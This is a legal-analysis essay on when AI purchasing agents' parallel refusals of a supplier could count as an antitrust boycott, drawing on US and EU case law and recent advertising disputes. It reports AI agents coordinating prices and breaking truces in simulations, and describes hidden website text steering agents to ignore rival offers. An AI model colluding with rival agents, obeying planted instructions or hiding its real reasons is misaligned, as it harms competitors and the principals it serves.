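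Agents do not always protect their profits. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), language-model sellers undercut one another until they were selling below cost. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices in a vending simulation, then broke 11 truces. An exclusion that depends on twelve agents this unreliable would probably not last long.

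The strongest reason to expect exclusion in larger markets is that many firms may use the same model. Anthropic found that agents with the same model and similar information often make identical choices. In one case, 18 of 30 agents that started a software project together gave their branch of the code the same name. Twelve distributors whose agents run on one model might all conclude that stocking the newcomer would start a price war. But the same similarity could also end the exclusion suddenly. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or cheat, they all adopted the same strategy and cheated at the same time.

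## When parallel refusals amount to an agreement

Twelve distributors can all refuse the valve maker without breaking US antitrust law, as long as each decides for itself. The Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919) that a business may choose whom it deals with, though the law restricts some monopolists. Agreeing with others to refuse someone can violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Each of these requires an agreement between at least two independent parties. If the distributors did agree, a court would still have to find their boycott unreasonable before ruling it illegal.

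Lawyers call a decision unilateral when a firm makes it alone and concerted when firms make it together. The agreement behind a concerted refusal can be tacit. Sethi's *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* lists phrases that courts have used for such an agreement, including a "meeting of minds" and a commitment to a common scheme. Firms seldom write these agreements down, so judges usually have to infer them from the firms' conduct.

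### Blacklists and warnings

In *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (1914), associations of retail lumber dealers circulated a list of wholesalers that had sold directly to consumers and so competed with the dealers they supplied. No dealer had promised to avoid the listed wholesalers, and the associations did not punish those who kept buying from them. The Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy anyway, because the list was meant to make dealers withhold their business and would naturally have that effect. The Court accepted that a dealer acting alone could lawfully have dropped a wholesaler for the same reason.

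Eleven years later, in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Court allowed cement makers to share information about customers to protect themselves from fraud. The makers often sold cement for a particular building job at a price fixed in advance, and the contractor paid only for what it took. When prices rose, some contractors used contracts with several makers to claim far more cement than the job needed. The makers' association collected details of these contracts so that members could refuse deliveries they did not owe. It also told members which customers were behind on their payments. The Court found no agreement about how members would use this information.

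The lumber dealers were trying to stop wholesalers from competing with them, while the cement makers were trying to avoid being cheated. This difference in purpose explains the different outcomes better than accuracy does, since the listed wholesalers really had sold to consumers. A shared record of a supplier's valves bursting below their rated pressure resembles the cement makers' reports. A list of valve makers that bypass distributors and sell directly to factories would be much closer to the lumber dealers' list, even if every entry were true.

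### Refusing because others will refuse

Refusals can depend on one another even if nobody circulates a blacklist. In 1934, the manager of Interstate Circuit, which dominated first-run cinemas in several Texas cities, wrote to eight film distributors that they would lose Interstate's business unless they stopped supplying their best films to second-run cinemas that charged less than 25 cents or showed the films in double bills. Each letter named all eight recipients. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business to the other seven, but all eight could profit if they all complied.

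The distributors largely did as Interstate asked, and there was no direct evidence that they had discussed it with one another. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court held that this was still a conspiracy, because each distributor knew that Interstate was inviting joint action and took part. The Court also counted against the distributors their failure to call as witnesses the executives who made the decisions.

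A later case, *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), concerned the Crest, a cinema in a Baltimore suburb. The major film distributors all refused to give it first-run films, which they reserved for downtown cinemas. Each could justify its refusal without mentioning the others, since downtown cinemas drew larger audiences and paid better. The Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict for the distributors and ruled that parallel behaviour alone does not prove an agreement.

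Firms may even take their rivals' likely reactions into account. If three petrol stations share a junction, each may keep its price high because it expects the others to match any cut. US courts call this conscious parallelism, and they permit it. Sethi's reasons for the rule are that parallel conduct often has innocent explanations and that a judge cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore its competitors.

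*Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000) is probably the closest precedent for a boycott of the valve maker. In the early 1990s, warehouse clubs such as Costco were selling toys more cheaply than Toys "R" Us, then the largest toy retailer in the United States. Toys "R" Us pressed manufacturers, including Mattel and Hasbro, to stop selling the clubs the same toys it stocked. The manufacturers wanted the clubs' business and were reluctant to give it up unless their rivals did too, so Toys "R" Us passed assurances between them that the others would take part. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the manufacturers had agreed among themselves, although they had dealt mainly with the retailer.

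Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The retailer is the hub, its separate deals with the manufacturers are the spokes, and the manufacturers' understanding with one another is the rim. Courts judge the separate deals more leniently if there is no rim.

### Plus factors

A plus factor is evidence, beyond the parallel conduct itself, that the firms had an agreement. Courts have no fixed list and weigh the evidence as a whole. The table applies four common plus factors to the twelve buying agents.

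| Plus factor | What it might look like | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Acting against one's own interest | An agent passes over a cheaper valve that its principal could sell at a profit | The principal would lose a rebate by stocking it |
| An invitation to act together | Someone proposes "a shared approach to supplier quality" to all twelve agents | A software vendor is recommending routine checks |
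| Communication between competitors | Agents tell one another whom they plan to refuse | Agents are warning one another about a specific fraud |
| Exchange of confidential information | All twelve distributors give their purchase records to one service, each knowing that the others do | The service uses each client's records only to advise that client |

A refusal that seems to go against a firm's own interest suggests an agreement but doesn't prove one. In the earlier example, a distributor could gain $600 in a month by stocking the new valve alone, so refusing it suggests an understanding with the other eleven. But the distributor would have an independent reason to refuse if stocking the valve would cost it more than $600 in other rebates. It might also refuse because it expects the others to retaliate, which is conscious parallelism and therefore lawful. Sethi describes a related "paradox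 of proof" in which having few firms and visible prices makes an illegal agreement easier to sustain but also less necessary.

Since 2007, claimants have had to allege more than parallel conduct before a case can proceed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, telephone and internet customers alleged that the big regional phone companies had agreed to obstruct new competitors and stay out of one another's territories. Their complaint relied mainly on the companies' similar conduct. The Supreme Court dismissed it because each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers and stay where it was, so the facts alleged did not make an agreement plausible.

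That rule disadvantages the target of a silent refusal. Claimants usually get access to the other side's files only after their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, and most of the valve maker's evidence would be in the twelve distributors' logs. Without those logs, the valve maker could show little more than that nobody replied.

### When rivals use the same software

The recent cases on shared software concern prices, but courts would probably look to them if distributors shared a tool for screening suppliers. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotels that licensed pricing software from Cendyn. The software combined each hotel's confidential data with its rivals' public prices. Hotels could reject the software's recommendations, although Cendyn advertised that they accepted 90% of them.

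The trial court found no agreement among the hotels. They had not pooled confidential data or promised to follow the software's recommendations, and they had started using it at different times. On appeal, the guests dropped the claim that the hotels had conspired with one another and argued that the software licences themselves restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in August 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026. The appeal therefore largely left open the question of when using the same software amounts to an agreement among competitors.

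Landlords who used RealPage's rent-setting software fared worse when a federal court in Tennessee allowed tenants' claims against them to proceed in 2023. The court was most persuaded by the fact that each landlord gave RealPage confidential data, knowing that its rivals did the same and that RealPage would use the data to advise them all. It did not treat the arrangement as automatically illegal. The Justice Department settled its own case against RealPage in November 2025, on terms that restrict the software's use of competitors' non-public data. The settlement is not a precedent, because no court ruled on whether the arrangement was illegal.

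The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp thinks *Gibson* was "quite wrong". Hovenkamp argues that rivals who each promise a software company that they will charge its recommended price have joined a price-fixing conspiracy, even if they never speak to one another. If the company only collects data and sends it back, without checking what its clients charge, they are exchanging information, which is usually not illegal in itself. It is less clear which of these arrangements RealPage was running. The Justice Department alleged that over 85% of clients' rents came within 5% of the recommendation, but according to the law firm Steptoe, the department also conceded that landlords rejected most recommendations for new leases.

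Sethi argues that courts pay too much attention to confidential data, because software can raise all its clients' prices without pooling their data. Sethi prefers a test by the economist Joseph Harrington. If the software advises each client separately, clients' average price should not depend on how many of their rivals also use it. If the price rises as more firms sign up, after allowing for costs and demand, the software is probably coordinating them. Sethi cites a study of places in Germany with only two petrol stations close together. Pricing software had no effect when only one station adopted it, but margins were 29% higher when both did.

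The same idea could work for refusals if investigators measured whether a given distributor's agent becomes more likely to refuse the new valve maker as the distributor's rivals adopt the same tool. Counting the suppliers that every distributor refuses would be misleading, because that number can grow whenever more distributors adopt a tool with the same flaw.

Steptoe gives an example that comes closer to a refusal. A marketing tool that learns from several firms' confidential results might detect that they all earn less when they pursue the same customers. It could then steer each firm towards different customers, much as if the firms had agreed not to poach each other's. Based on decisions so far, Steptoe expects the legal risk to be limited to tools that draw on competitors' confidential information.

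California has gone further with AB 325, in force since January 2026, which covers software that two or more firms use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices or other commercial terms, including availability. Nobody may use or distribute such software as part of a conspiracy, or coerce another firm into adopting its recommendations. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because a complaint need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Hovenkamp believes that *Gibson* would have been decided differently under the ban on coercion. That is debatable, since the hotels were free to reject the recommendations. The easier pleading rule might have helped the guests more.

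### The European concerted practice

EU law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching an agreement. Parallel conduct remains lawful if firms act independently. Under the 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, parallel conduct proves coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation.

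The *Eturas* case (2016) concerned a Lithuanian booking platform that many travel agencies used. Its administrator sent the agencies a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, and changed the software to apply the cap. An agency could still give larger discounts, but doing so took extra steps. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that if an agency knew of the message and did nothing, a court could presume it had taken part in the collusion. The agency could rebut this by showing that it had publicly objected, reported the message to the authorities or regularly given larger discounts. The cap in the software was not enough to implicate an agency that did not know of the message, unless other evidence showed that it had tacitly accepted the cap.

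If a purchasing platform told twelve distributors that it would hide a certain supplier, and their staff read the message and said nothing, their silence could count against them. It is uncertain whether it would if only their agents had read the message. Treating everything in an agent's inbox as known to the firm would make the firm responsible for messages that no employee saw. But if only human knowledge counted, a firm could avoid liability by leaving its agent to read its messages.

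### Can agents make the agreement?

In most of these cases, people made the important decisions. The argument that AI agents' parallel refusals can themselves be an agreement has three premises:

1. Agents can form a common scheme.
2. The messages or signals they exchange are evidence of it.
3. The law attributes an agent's acts to its principal.

If all three are true, the twelve distributors could be parties to a boycott that no employee discussed.

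#### Forming a common scheme

One objection is that programs can respond to one another without having a scheme. Schwartz (2026), in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, describes two booksellers on Amazon who automated their prices in 2011. One set its price at about 0.998 times the other's, and the other set its at about 1.27 times the first's. Each daily update raised both prices by around 27%, and a book about flies eventually cost more than $23 million. Neither seller had agreed to anything or wanted this result. Schwartz argues that common pricing tools can keep prices high in the same unintended way, and that the Sherman Act does not cover them.

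Hovenkamp also holds that collusion requires human participation, and that liability depends on what those people agreed to do. Sethi replies that antitrust law concerns economic effects, so the test is whether a program rewards rivals for cooperating and punishes them for competing. Intent is relevant only as a clue to the likely effects. On this view, choosing such a program is an avoidable act, like sending an invitation to collude, and a court can forbid it without setting prices.

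Sethi's proposal would extend the law considerably, and *Gibson* weighs against it. But the objection about intent is weaker for language-model agents than for the booksellers' formulas. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices. If people had exchanged those messages, a court would have little trouble finding an agreement. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether it matters that software wrote them.

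The remedy may be simpler for refusals than for prices. A court could forbid distributors from letting their agents treat other buyers' refusals as a reason to refuse, and leave them free to reject the valve maker on other grounds. But as Schwartz's discussion of pricing suggests, machine-learning systems can often reconstruct information their developers have withheld, so an agent might infer other refusals from a supplier's falling sales.

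#### Reading the signals

Signals sent through software can be evidence of collusion. In the early 1990s, US airlines entered planned fare increases in a shared database and used codes to link fares on different routes. If rivals did not follow, an airline could postpone its increase. The Justice Department argued that these entries mainly served to communicate with competitors, because travellers could not yet buy tickets at the new fares. The airlines settled in 1994 and agreed to stop most such announcements. An agent would be sending a similar signal if it announced that it would drop the valve maker next month if other buyers did too.

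Many signals also have legitimate uses, as the cement case shows, and outsiders can plant others. Prompers, Ford and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic AI* that a supplier could hide text on its website telling visiting agents to ignore competing offers. If a rival of the valve maker did this and all twelve agents obeyed, they might turn the valve maker away on the same day and record similar reasons, even though the distributors had agreed to nothing. The rival would be to blame. But if competitors knowingly planted such text to influence one another's agents, Prompers and colleagues think it could be collusion.

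#### Answering for the agent

The third premise has the strongest support. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm is liable for what its algorithm does, just as it is for the actions of an employee or consultant working under its direction or control. US companies can also be liable for illegal agreements that employees make in the course of their work, even if senior managers knew nothing about them. Sethi argues that companies should be liable for their AI systems on the same basis, which would give them a reason to test and monitor those systems.

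Attributing an agent's refusal to its distributor establishes only a unilateral decision, unless the agent also agreed to something. Agreements within a single company do not count either. The Supreme Court held in *Copperweld* (1984) that a parent company cannot conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns, and by the same reasoning two agents that belong to one distributor could not conspire. Twelve copies of one model that serve twelve competing distributors could conspire, because they act for separate businesses.

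Schwartz proposes a duty of care that would apply even without an agreement. Firms that use pricing software would have to make sure that it does not follow rivals' prices too readily, whether or not they meant to collude. An equivalent duty for buying agents would require distributors to check that their agents don't refuse suppliers just because others have. This could help where antitrust law offers no remedy, although a court would have to decide how much copying is unreasonable.

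The FTC might also be able to use Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition and can apply even without an agreement. In 2024, a federal court let the agency proceed with a claim that Amazon had used an algorithm called Project Nessie to induce other shops to raise their prices. But the agency had alleged that Amazon did this deliberately, and Schwartz doubts that Section 5 would apply where nobody intended the harm.

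### The valve maker's four cases

If agents post accurate reports of a supplier's faulty valves and each distributor decides for itself what to do, the closest precedent is the cement case. The distributors move towards an agreement if they or their agents promise to exclude anyone listed in the record. A rule against buying from the thirteenth distributor would be further evidence of a common scheme, but not proof.

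Eleven agents would not have refused to buy from the supplier without seeing another agent refuse, so their decisions are not independent in the ordinary sense. But none of them promised anything, and none gains from the others' refusals. They treated other buyers' conduct as information, which US and EU law generally allow. Sethi's theory probably would not cover them either, because they don't reward one another for refusing or punish one another for buying. An agreement would be more plausible if one agent had asked the others to stay away and they had complied.

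The misread safety certificate is probably the easiest case for the distributors to defend. Each has a reason to refuse that does not depend on the others, as with the Crest cinema, even though the reason here is mistaken. Using the same model does not change that. It would matter if the distributors had chosen the model together to apply the same standards, or had used it to pool confidential records about suppliers. AB 325 would probably not apply to a tool that reads only suppliers' web pages, because such a tool uses no competitor data.

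If the distributors leave out the cheaper valve to protect their profits, the legal outcome depends on how the larger manufacturer arranged its rebates. If it offered each distributor a rebate that was worth having whatever the others did, the distributors have separate contracts with the manufacturer but no agreement with one another. A court could still examine those contracts for their effect on competition. If the manufacturer also assured each distributor that the other eleven would refuse the newcomer, and they refused in reliance on that assurance, the case would closely resemble *Toys "R" Us*.

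The newcomer is in the hardest position when nobody gave any assurances and each agent worked out for itself that stocking the valve would start a price war. Current US law would probably treat this as conscious parallelism and allow it. Sethi would call it a tacit agreement if tests showed that the agents punished any distributor that stocked the valve. Such punishment would be hard to show, since stocking the valve in response is also ordinary competition.

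## When a collective refusal is unlawful and when it is legitimate

Even if the valve maker obtains the distributors' logs and finds messages in which all twelve agreed not to buy from it, it could still lose in court, because since 1911 the Supreme Court has read Section 1 of the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade. How hard it is to show that a boycott was unreasonable depends on which of two tests the court applies.

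### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Under the per se rule, a court treats certain kinds of agreement as unlawful without asking what effect they had. Price-fixing among competitors is the standard example. The firms cannot defend themselves by arguing that their prices were fair or that the firms were too small to affect the market. The rule spares courts long trials over agreements that almost always do harm.

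Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits. The Supreme Court set out three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The claimant must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. It can do this directly, for instance with evidence of higher prices, or indirectly, by showing that the defendants had market power and that the agreement was likely to do harm. Market power is the ability to profitably raise prices or exclude others. If the claimant succeeds, the defendants must show that the agreement also helped competition, perhaps by improving a product. The claimant can then argue that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a much less restrictive way.

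In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court observed that nearly all rule-of-reason cases in the previous 45 years had failed at the first step. The choice of test therefore often decides the case.

Boycotts fit neither test well. An agreement to cut off a rival's supplies can do as much damage as price-fixing, but joint refusals are also part of ordinary cooperation. A sports league turns away teams that won't follow its rules, and a buying cooperative needs some way to remove members that don't pay. If every joint refusal were illegal per se, these organisations could hardly function.

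### From dress designs to telephone equipment

American dressmakers in the 1930s had little legal protection against rivals that copied their designs and sold the copies cheaply. A group of them formed the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, and fined members that broke the rules. Its members sold more than 60% of the more expensive dresses on the market. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled against the Guild. It held that the FTC did not have to consider evidence of the harm done by copying, and that the dressmakers would have had no right to set up a private system to punish copying even if it had been illegal.

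*Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959) concerned a much smaller market. Klor's was an appliance shop in San Francisco, next door to a department store owned by Broadway-Hale. It alleged that Broadway-Hale had used its buying power to get manufacturers such as General Electric and RCA, and their distributors, to stop supplying Klor's or to charge it more. The defendants replied that the public had lost nothing, because hundreds of other shops sold the same appliances, some of them a few blocks away. The Court rejected this defence and held that a boycott could be illegal even if its victim was a single merchant whose ruin would make little difference to the economy.

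On these two precedents alone, the valve maker would have a strong case. The U.S. Supreme Court later narrowed them, beginning with *Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc. v. Pacific Stationery & Printing Co.* (1985). Northwest was a cooperative that bought office supplies for retailers. Non-members could buy from it at the same price as members, but members received a share of the profits, so their supplies effectively cost less. The cooperative expelled one member, Pacific Stationery, without explanation, notice or a hearing.

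An appeals court held that the lack of any procedure made the expulsion illegal per se. The Supreme Court disagreed, and distinguished *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), a decision about fair procedure. It reasoned that whether an expulsion violates the Sherman Act does not depend on whether there was a hearing. The per se rule would apply only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something that competitors needed. So the silence of a refusal, even if unfair to the target, is not in itself an antitrust offence.

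A year later, in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Court condemned a boycott under the rule of reason without a long study of the market. Dental insurers in Indiana wanted X-rays to check whether treatment was necessary, and a group of dentists agreed not to send them. The group had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around one town and about two thirds of the dentists around another. The Court declined to apply the per se rule, which it said courts had generally kept for firms with market power that boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. It still found the agreement illegal, because insurers in those towns had been unable to get the X-rays and the dentists had no good justification. The dentists argued that insurers might misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for necessary care, but the Court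 would not let them withhold information on the ground that their customers might use it badly.

In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the least encouraging precedent for an excluded supplier, the Court held that one buyer's choice between two suppliers is not a per se illegal boycott, even if the buyer has a bad reason. Discon, which removed obsolete telephone equipment, alleged that a buyer in the NYNEX telephone group had dropped it for a more expensive rival that secretly paid part of the money back. NYNEX could pass the higher cost on to telephone customers, and Discon went out of business. The Court accepted that this might have been a fraud on the regulator and on customers, but it still required Discon to show harm to competition as well as to itself. It distinguished *Klor's* because the manufacturers in that case had allegedly agreed with one another.

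If one distributor dropped the valve maker in return for a rebate, its position would be much like NYNEX's. An agreement among all twelve distributors would be horizontal, unlike NYNEX's, but courts might still not apply the per se rule. The Court has said that judges should apply that rule only to restraints they have considerable experience with, and no judge has experience with boycotts by AI agents.

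### Economic and political boycotts

In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped buying from white-owned shops. Their demands included that local officials desegregate schools and hire Black police officers. People stood outside the shops to see who went in, and organisers read out and published the names of those who broke the boycott. The merchants sued and won about $1.25 million in the state courts. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that the First Amendment protected the peaceful parts of the boycott, including the publication of names, and that only people responsible for violence could be liable for the damage it caused.

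Lawyers in Washington, D.C., tried to rely on that decision. In 1983, about 100 lawyers who regularly represented poor defendants stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay, which was $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. They publicised their campaign and argued that low pay led to poor representation. The city soon gave them a rise. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se. The lawyers were competitors who had agreed to withhold their services to get a higher price, whereas the residents of Claiborne County wanted equal treatment and gained no commercial advantage by staying out of the shops.

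The distinction is clear at the extremes but less clear for businesses that boycott a firm for moral reasons and gain nothing from it. Like the lawyers, they compete with one another, but their aims are closer to those of the residents. Motives can also be mixed. A retailer that refuses goods made by forced labour may sincerely object to them and also welcome less competition from cheap imports.

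### X and the advertisers

Two advertising disputes have tested how these rules apply when many buyers refuse to deal with the same seller. Both concern "brand safety", the practice of keeping advertisements away from content that could damage the advertiser's reputation.

X, formerly Twitter, sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large companies in 2024. The federation had run a brand-safety group called the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, or GARM. X alleged that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising on the site in late 2022, after Elon Musk bought it, and that dozens more cut their spending substantially. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* reports that the federation said its standards were voluntary. The companies said that each had decided for itself. They cited concerns about brand safety after Musk fired staff who had kept the site suitable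 for family brands, according to Scarcella's *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*.

On 26 March 2026, Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case without deciding whether there had been an agreement. She ruled that even if there had been a boycott, X had not suffered an antitrust injury, which is a loss of the kind antitrust law exists to prevent, caused by whatever makes the conduct illegal. Private claimants have had to show one since *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), in which bowling alley owners complained that a large company had taken over failing competitors and kept them open. The takeovers may have been illegal, but the owners lost money only because those competitors had survived.

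Boyle gave two reasons. First, X had not alleged that the boycott was meant to help a rival social media company take over the market. One defendant, Pinterest, sold advertising on its own site, but X did not claim that advertisers had promised to use Pinterest instead. Second, the advertisers had not tried to stop anyone else from buying advertising on X. This distinguished them from the lumber dealers in *Eastern States*, who stood between wholesalers and consumers and punished wholesalers for going around them. GARM's members bought advertising for themselves, so in Boyle's view a joint decision by them was equivalent to customers deciding not to buy.

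The American Antitrust Institute takes no side on whether X should win, but its *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* argues that Boyle confused antitrust injury with the separate question of whether the boycott harmed competition. In its view, a court considering antitrust injury should assume that the boycott was illegal and ask whether the claimant's loss came from the part that reduced competition. It argues that X's loss did, because X alleged that buyers with joint power over the market had shut it out. The distinction seems sound, but it may not save X's case, because Boyle also found that X had not adequately alleged harm to competition.

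Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, disputes that a boycott must involve a competitor of the target. When members of a trade association act together to get better terms from a trading partner, they harm that partner directly, as the dentists harmed the insurers and the lawyers harmed the city in their respective cases. Both cases show that a boycott can be illegal even when no rival of the target is behind it. However, the FTC brought both cases, and only private claimants have to show antitrust injury, so neither case decides whether X can sue.

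Supporters of the dismissal see X as a seller that lost its customers. The Cato Institute's *Judge Tosses Musk's Antitrust Suit Against Departing X Advertisers* argues that nobody profited improperly, that consumers lost nothing, and that the advertisers did not use economic pressure to force anyone into a cartel. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, a strongly partisan commentary, cites one of X's own exhibits, in which the head of GARM told a member that advertising decisions were entirely up to the member. It also notes that GARM closed within days of the lawsuit. If the threat of a weak claim can close such a group, other companies may be afraid to share information about risks.

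X appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, in case No. 26-10394. It settled with the federation in late July 2026 (Holt, 2026, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*) but continued against ten advertisers. In its opening brief, quoted in Ars Technica's *X wants to keep suing advertisers* (2026), X calls the case "an unusually brazen group boycott". The Justice Department supported X in August, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and others have since asked the court to uphold the dismissal. They argue that X sued only because it had lost customers to competitors, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*. As of early December 2026, the Fifth Circuit does not appear to have ruled.

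### The FTC's orders against advertising agencies

In April 2026, weeks after X lost, the FTC and eight states brought a complaint against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, three of the largest agencies that buy advertising space for other companies. The complaint alleged that from 2018 the agencies and their main competitors had worked through trade groups, including GARM, to set a common "Brand Safety Floor". Websites that carried content classed as misinformation under the floor risked losing advertising altogether. The three agencies settled, and the FTC later reached a similar settlement with a fourth, Havas. The orders forbid them to agree on common brand-safety standards or to restrict advertising on politically biased criteria. A federal court approved all four orders, but because the agencies settled, no judge decided whether the alleged conduct was illegal.

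The orders and Boyle's ruling can be reconciled. The FTC does not have to show antitrust injury, and it alleges harm to advertisers, whereas X complained of its own losses as a seller of advertising space. The FTC argues that agencies should compete for advertisers by offering better or cheaper brand-safety tools, and that a common floor deprived advertisers of that choice. A court could accept that the agencies harmed their clients and still hold that X had no claim.

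The FTC has not always described the harm in this way. In a related case about its investigation of Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog that Musk had sued, an FTC lawyer told an appeals court that collusion among advertisers "reduces advertising on certain platforms in violation of the antitrust laws", which is much closer to X's theory. Claims Journal's *FTC Close to Settlements in Ad Boycott Probe, Lawyer Says* (2026) reports that a judge pointed to earlier remarks by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson about using advertiser boycotts to "go after the radical left". The lawyer replied that collusion is a legitimate concern whatever the advertisers' views.

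An earlier FTC order, imposed in 2025 when the ad agency Omnicom bought its rival IPG, bars Omnicom from steering spending away from publishers because of their politics unless a client expressly and individually tells it to. *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*, by the consumer group Public Knowledge, argues that tens of thousands of advertisers decide for themselves where to advertise, that there is little firm evidence of collusion, and that the order served the Trump administration's political aims. The Cato Institute adds that government action against ideological boycotts may violate the First Amendment. The FTC maintains that the order leaves each advertiser free to choose where its advertisements appear.

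The FTC's complaint rests on the conventional principle that competitors can harm customers by agreeing on quality as well as on price. Whether the agencies agreed remains untested, as does whether a common minimum standard left advertisers worse off or saved them the trouble of writing their own.

### Ruined, but with no claim

A boycott can ruin a firm without giving it an antitrust claim, because the law protects competition rather than individual competitors. Suppose 200 makers sell equally good valves at the same price, and twelve distributors agree to drop one of them. The distributors' customers can still buy as many valves at the same price. The excluded maker may go bankrupt, but its claim would probably fail at the first step of the rule of reason. If it had been the only maker charging a lower price, customers would pay more after its exclusion, and its claim would be much stronger.

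The Fifth Circuit applied this reasoning in January 2026 to a pharmacy's complaint that a large pharmacy benefit manager had shut it out of its network. Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2026 First-Quarter Update* (2026) reports that the pharmacy lost partly because it had alleged only "harm to a competitor, not harm to consumers". The Supreme Court held in *Atlantic Richfield v. USA Petroleum* (1990) that private claimants must show antitrust injury, not just a loss, even for a per se violation.

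The rule reasonably limits private suits, since successful claimants recover three times their losses and firms might otherwise sue whenever a customer left. The rule is harder to justify when the same agents exclude many small suppliers, because a court that considers each supplier separately may find every time that the market has hardly changed. If the distributors' shared tool removed 150 of the 200 valve makers, the remaining 50 might be able to raise their prices, but none of the 150 could easily show that its own exclusion was the cause. A government investigation could consider all 150 together. An individual supplier may do better with another kind of claim, such as defamation if the agents relied on a false report.

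### Four agreements among agents

In all of the following cases, we assume that the twelve distributors, which together make up most of the market, are responsible for an agreement between their agents.

The agents might agree to stop buying from a supplier that has demonstrably sold mislabelled valves. The *Fashion Originators' Guild* decision is a warning here, because a network of agents could easily reproduce the dressmakers' inspectors, tribunals and list of offenders. But the Guild was attacking its members' competitors, and distributors do not compete with a valve maker, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. With thousands of other suppliers available, excluding this one should not raise prices, and the threat of exclusion should reduce fraud. The distributors would have a weaker case if the ban never ended, or if simply sharing the test results would have protected buyers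 just as well.

Extending the ban to the thirteenth distributor, which still buys from the cheat, would be much riskier because that distributor competes with the other twelve. If the twelve used their combined buying power to make manufacturers stop supplying it, the case would resemble *Klor's*, and a court might refuse to consider the original fraud as a justification.

Shared safety standards are usually easier to justify, but competitors can abuse them. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a trade association had refused to approve its gas burner after tests that were not objective and were partly influenced by its competitors. It also alleged that gas companies then refused to supply gas for the burner. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. An agreement to buy only valves that hold their rated pressure in an independent test would be easier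 to defend than one that excludes "unsuitable" suppliers.

The FTC's theory about advertising raises another difficulty because distributors could compete on how carefully they screen suppliers. One customer may want the strictest checks, while another may prefer a cheap valve for a garden tap. Human buyers may need a common standard because checking each supplier against each customer's wishes takes too long. An agent can do this easily, so agents have less need to agree on a common standard.

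Suppose next that the agents agree to reject a supplier because it uses forced labour. If the distributors gain nothing from this, they can argue that they more closely resemble the residents of Claiborne County than the Washington lawyers. But the First Amendment protected the Claiborne County boycott as a protest that people joined to make their demands heard. When agents refuse silently, neither the supplier nor the public learns of the objection. The distributors' argument would be stronger if they announced their objection, and weaker if nobody at any of the twelve had thought about the matter.

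The Omnicom order suggests a practical rule for such cases, although it binds only one company. An agent could refuse suppliers on ethical grounds if its own principal expressly asked it to, but not because a group of firms or agents had settled on a common policy. The rule would be harder to apply to a developer that built the objection into its model. If the developer did so on its own initiative, it made no agreement with the distributors to boycott anyone, so Section 1 might not apply.

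An agreement to cut off a discounter is the most likely of the four to be illegal. If the twelve distributors keep a cheap valve off the market to protect their margins, they are doing indirectly what they could not legally do by fixing prices. The FTC warns that boycotts of price cutters are especially likely to cause concern. It also brought a case against California car dealers that boycotted a newspaper to stop it explaining how readers could use wholesale prices when buying a car. Like X's advertisers, the dealers were customers of the publisher they boycotted. The difference was that they sold cars to its readers and stood to profit if those readers knew less. The maker of the cheap valve could satisfy both of Boyle's concerns if a larger manufacturer had organised the boycott to keep out a rival and factories paid more for valves as a result.

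### Whose purpose counts

In several of these cases, the outcome depends partly on why the parties refused. When agents made the decision, courts could look for the reason in three places, but none is reliable. The distributor's instruction to maximise profit is lawful and doesn't mention the valve maker. The developer may know nothing about the valve market. The agent may have recorded its reasons, but the reasons language models give can omit what actually influenced their decisions.

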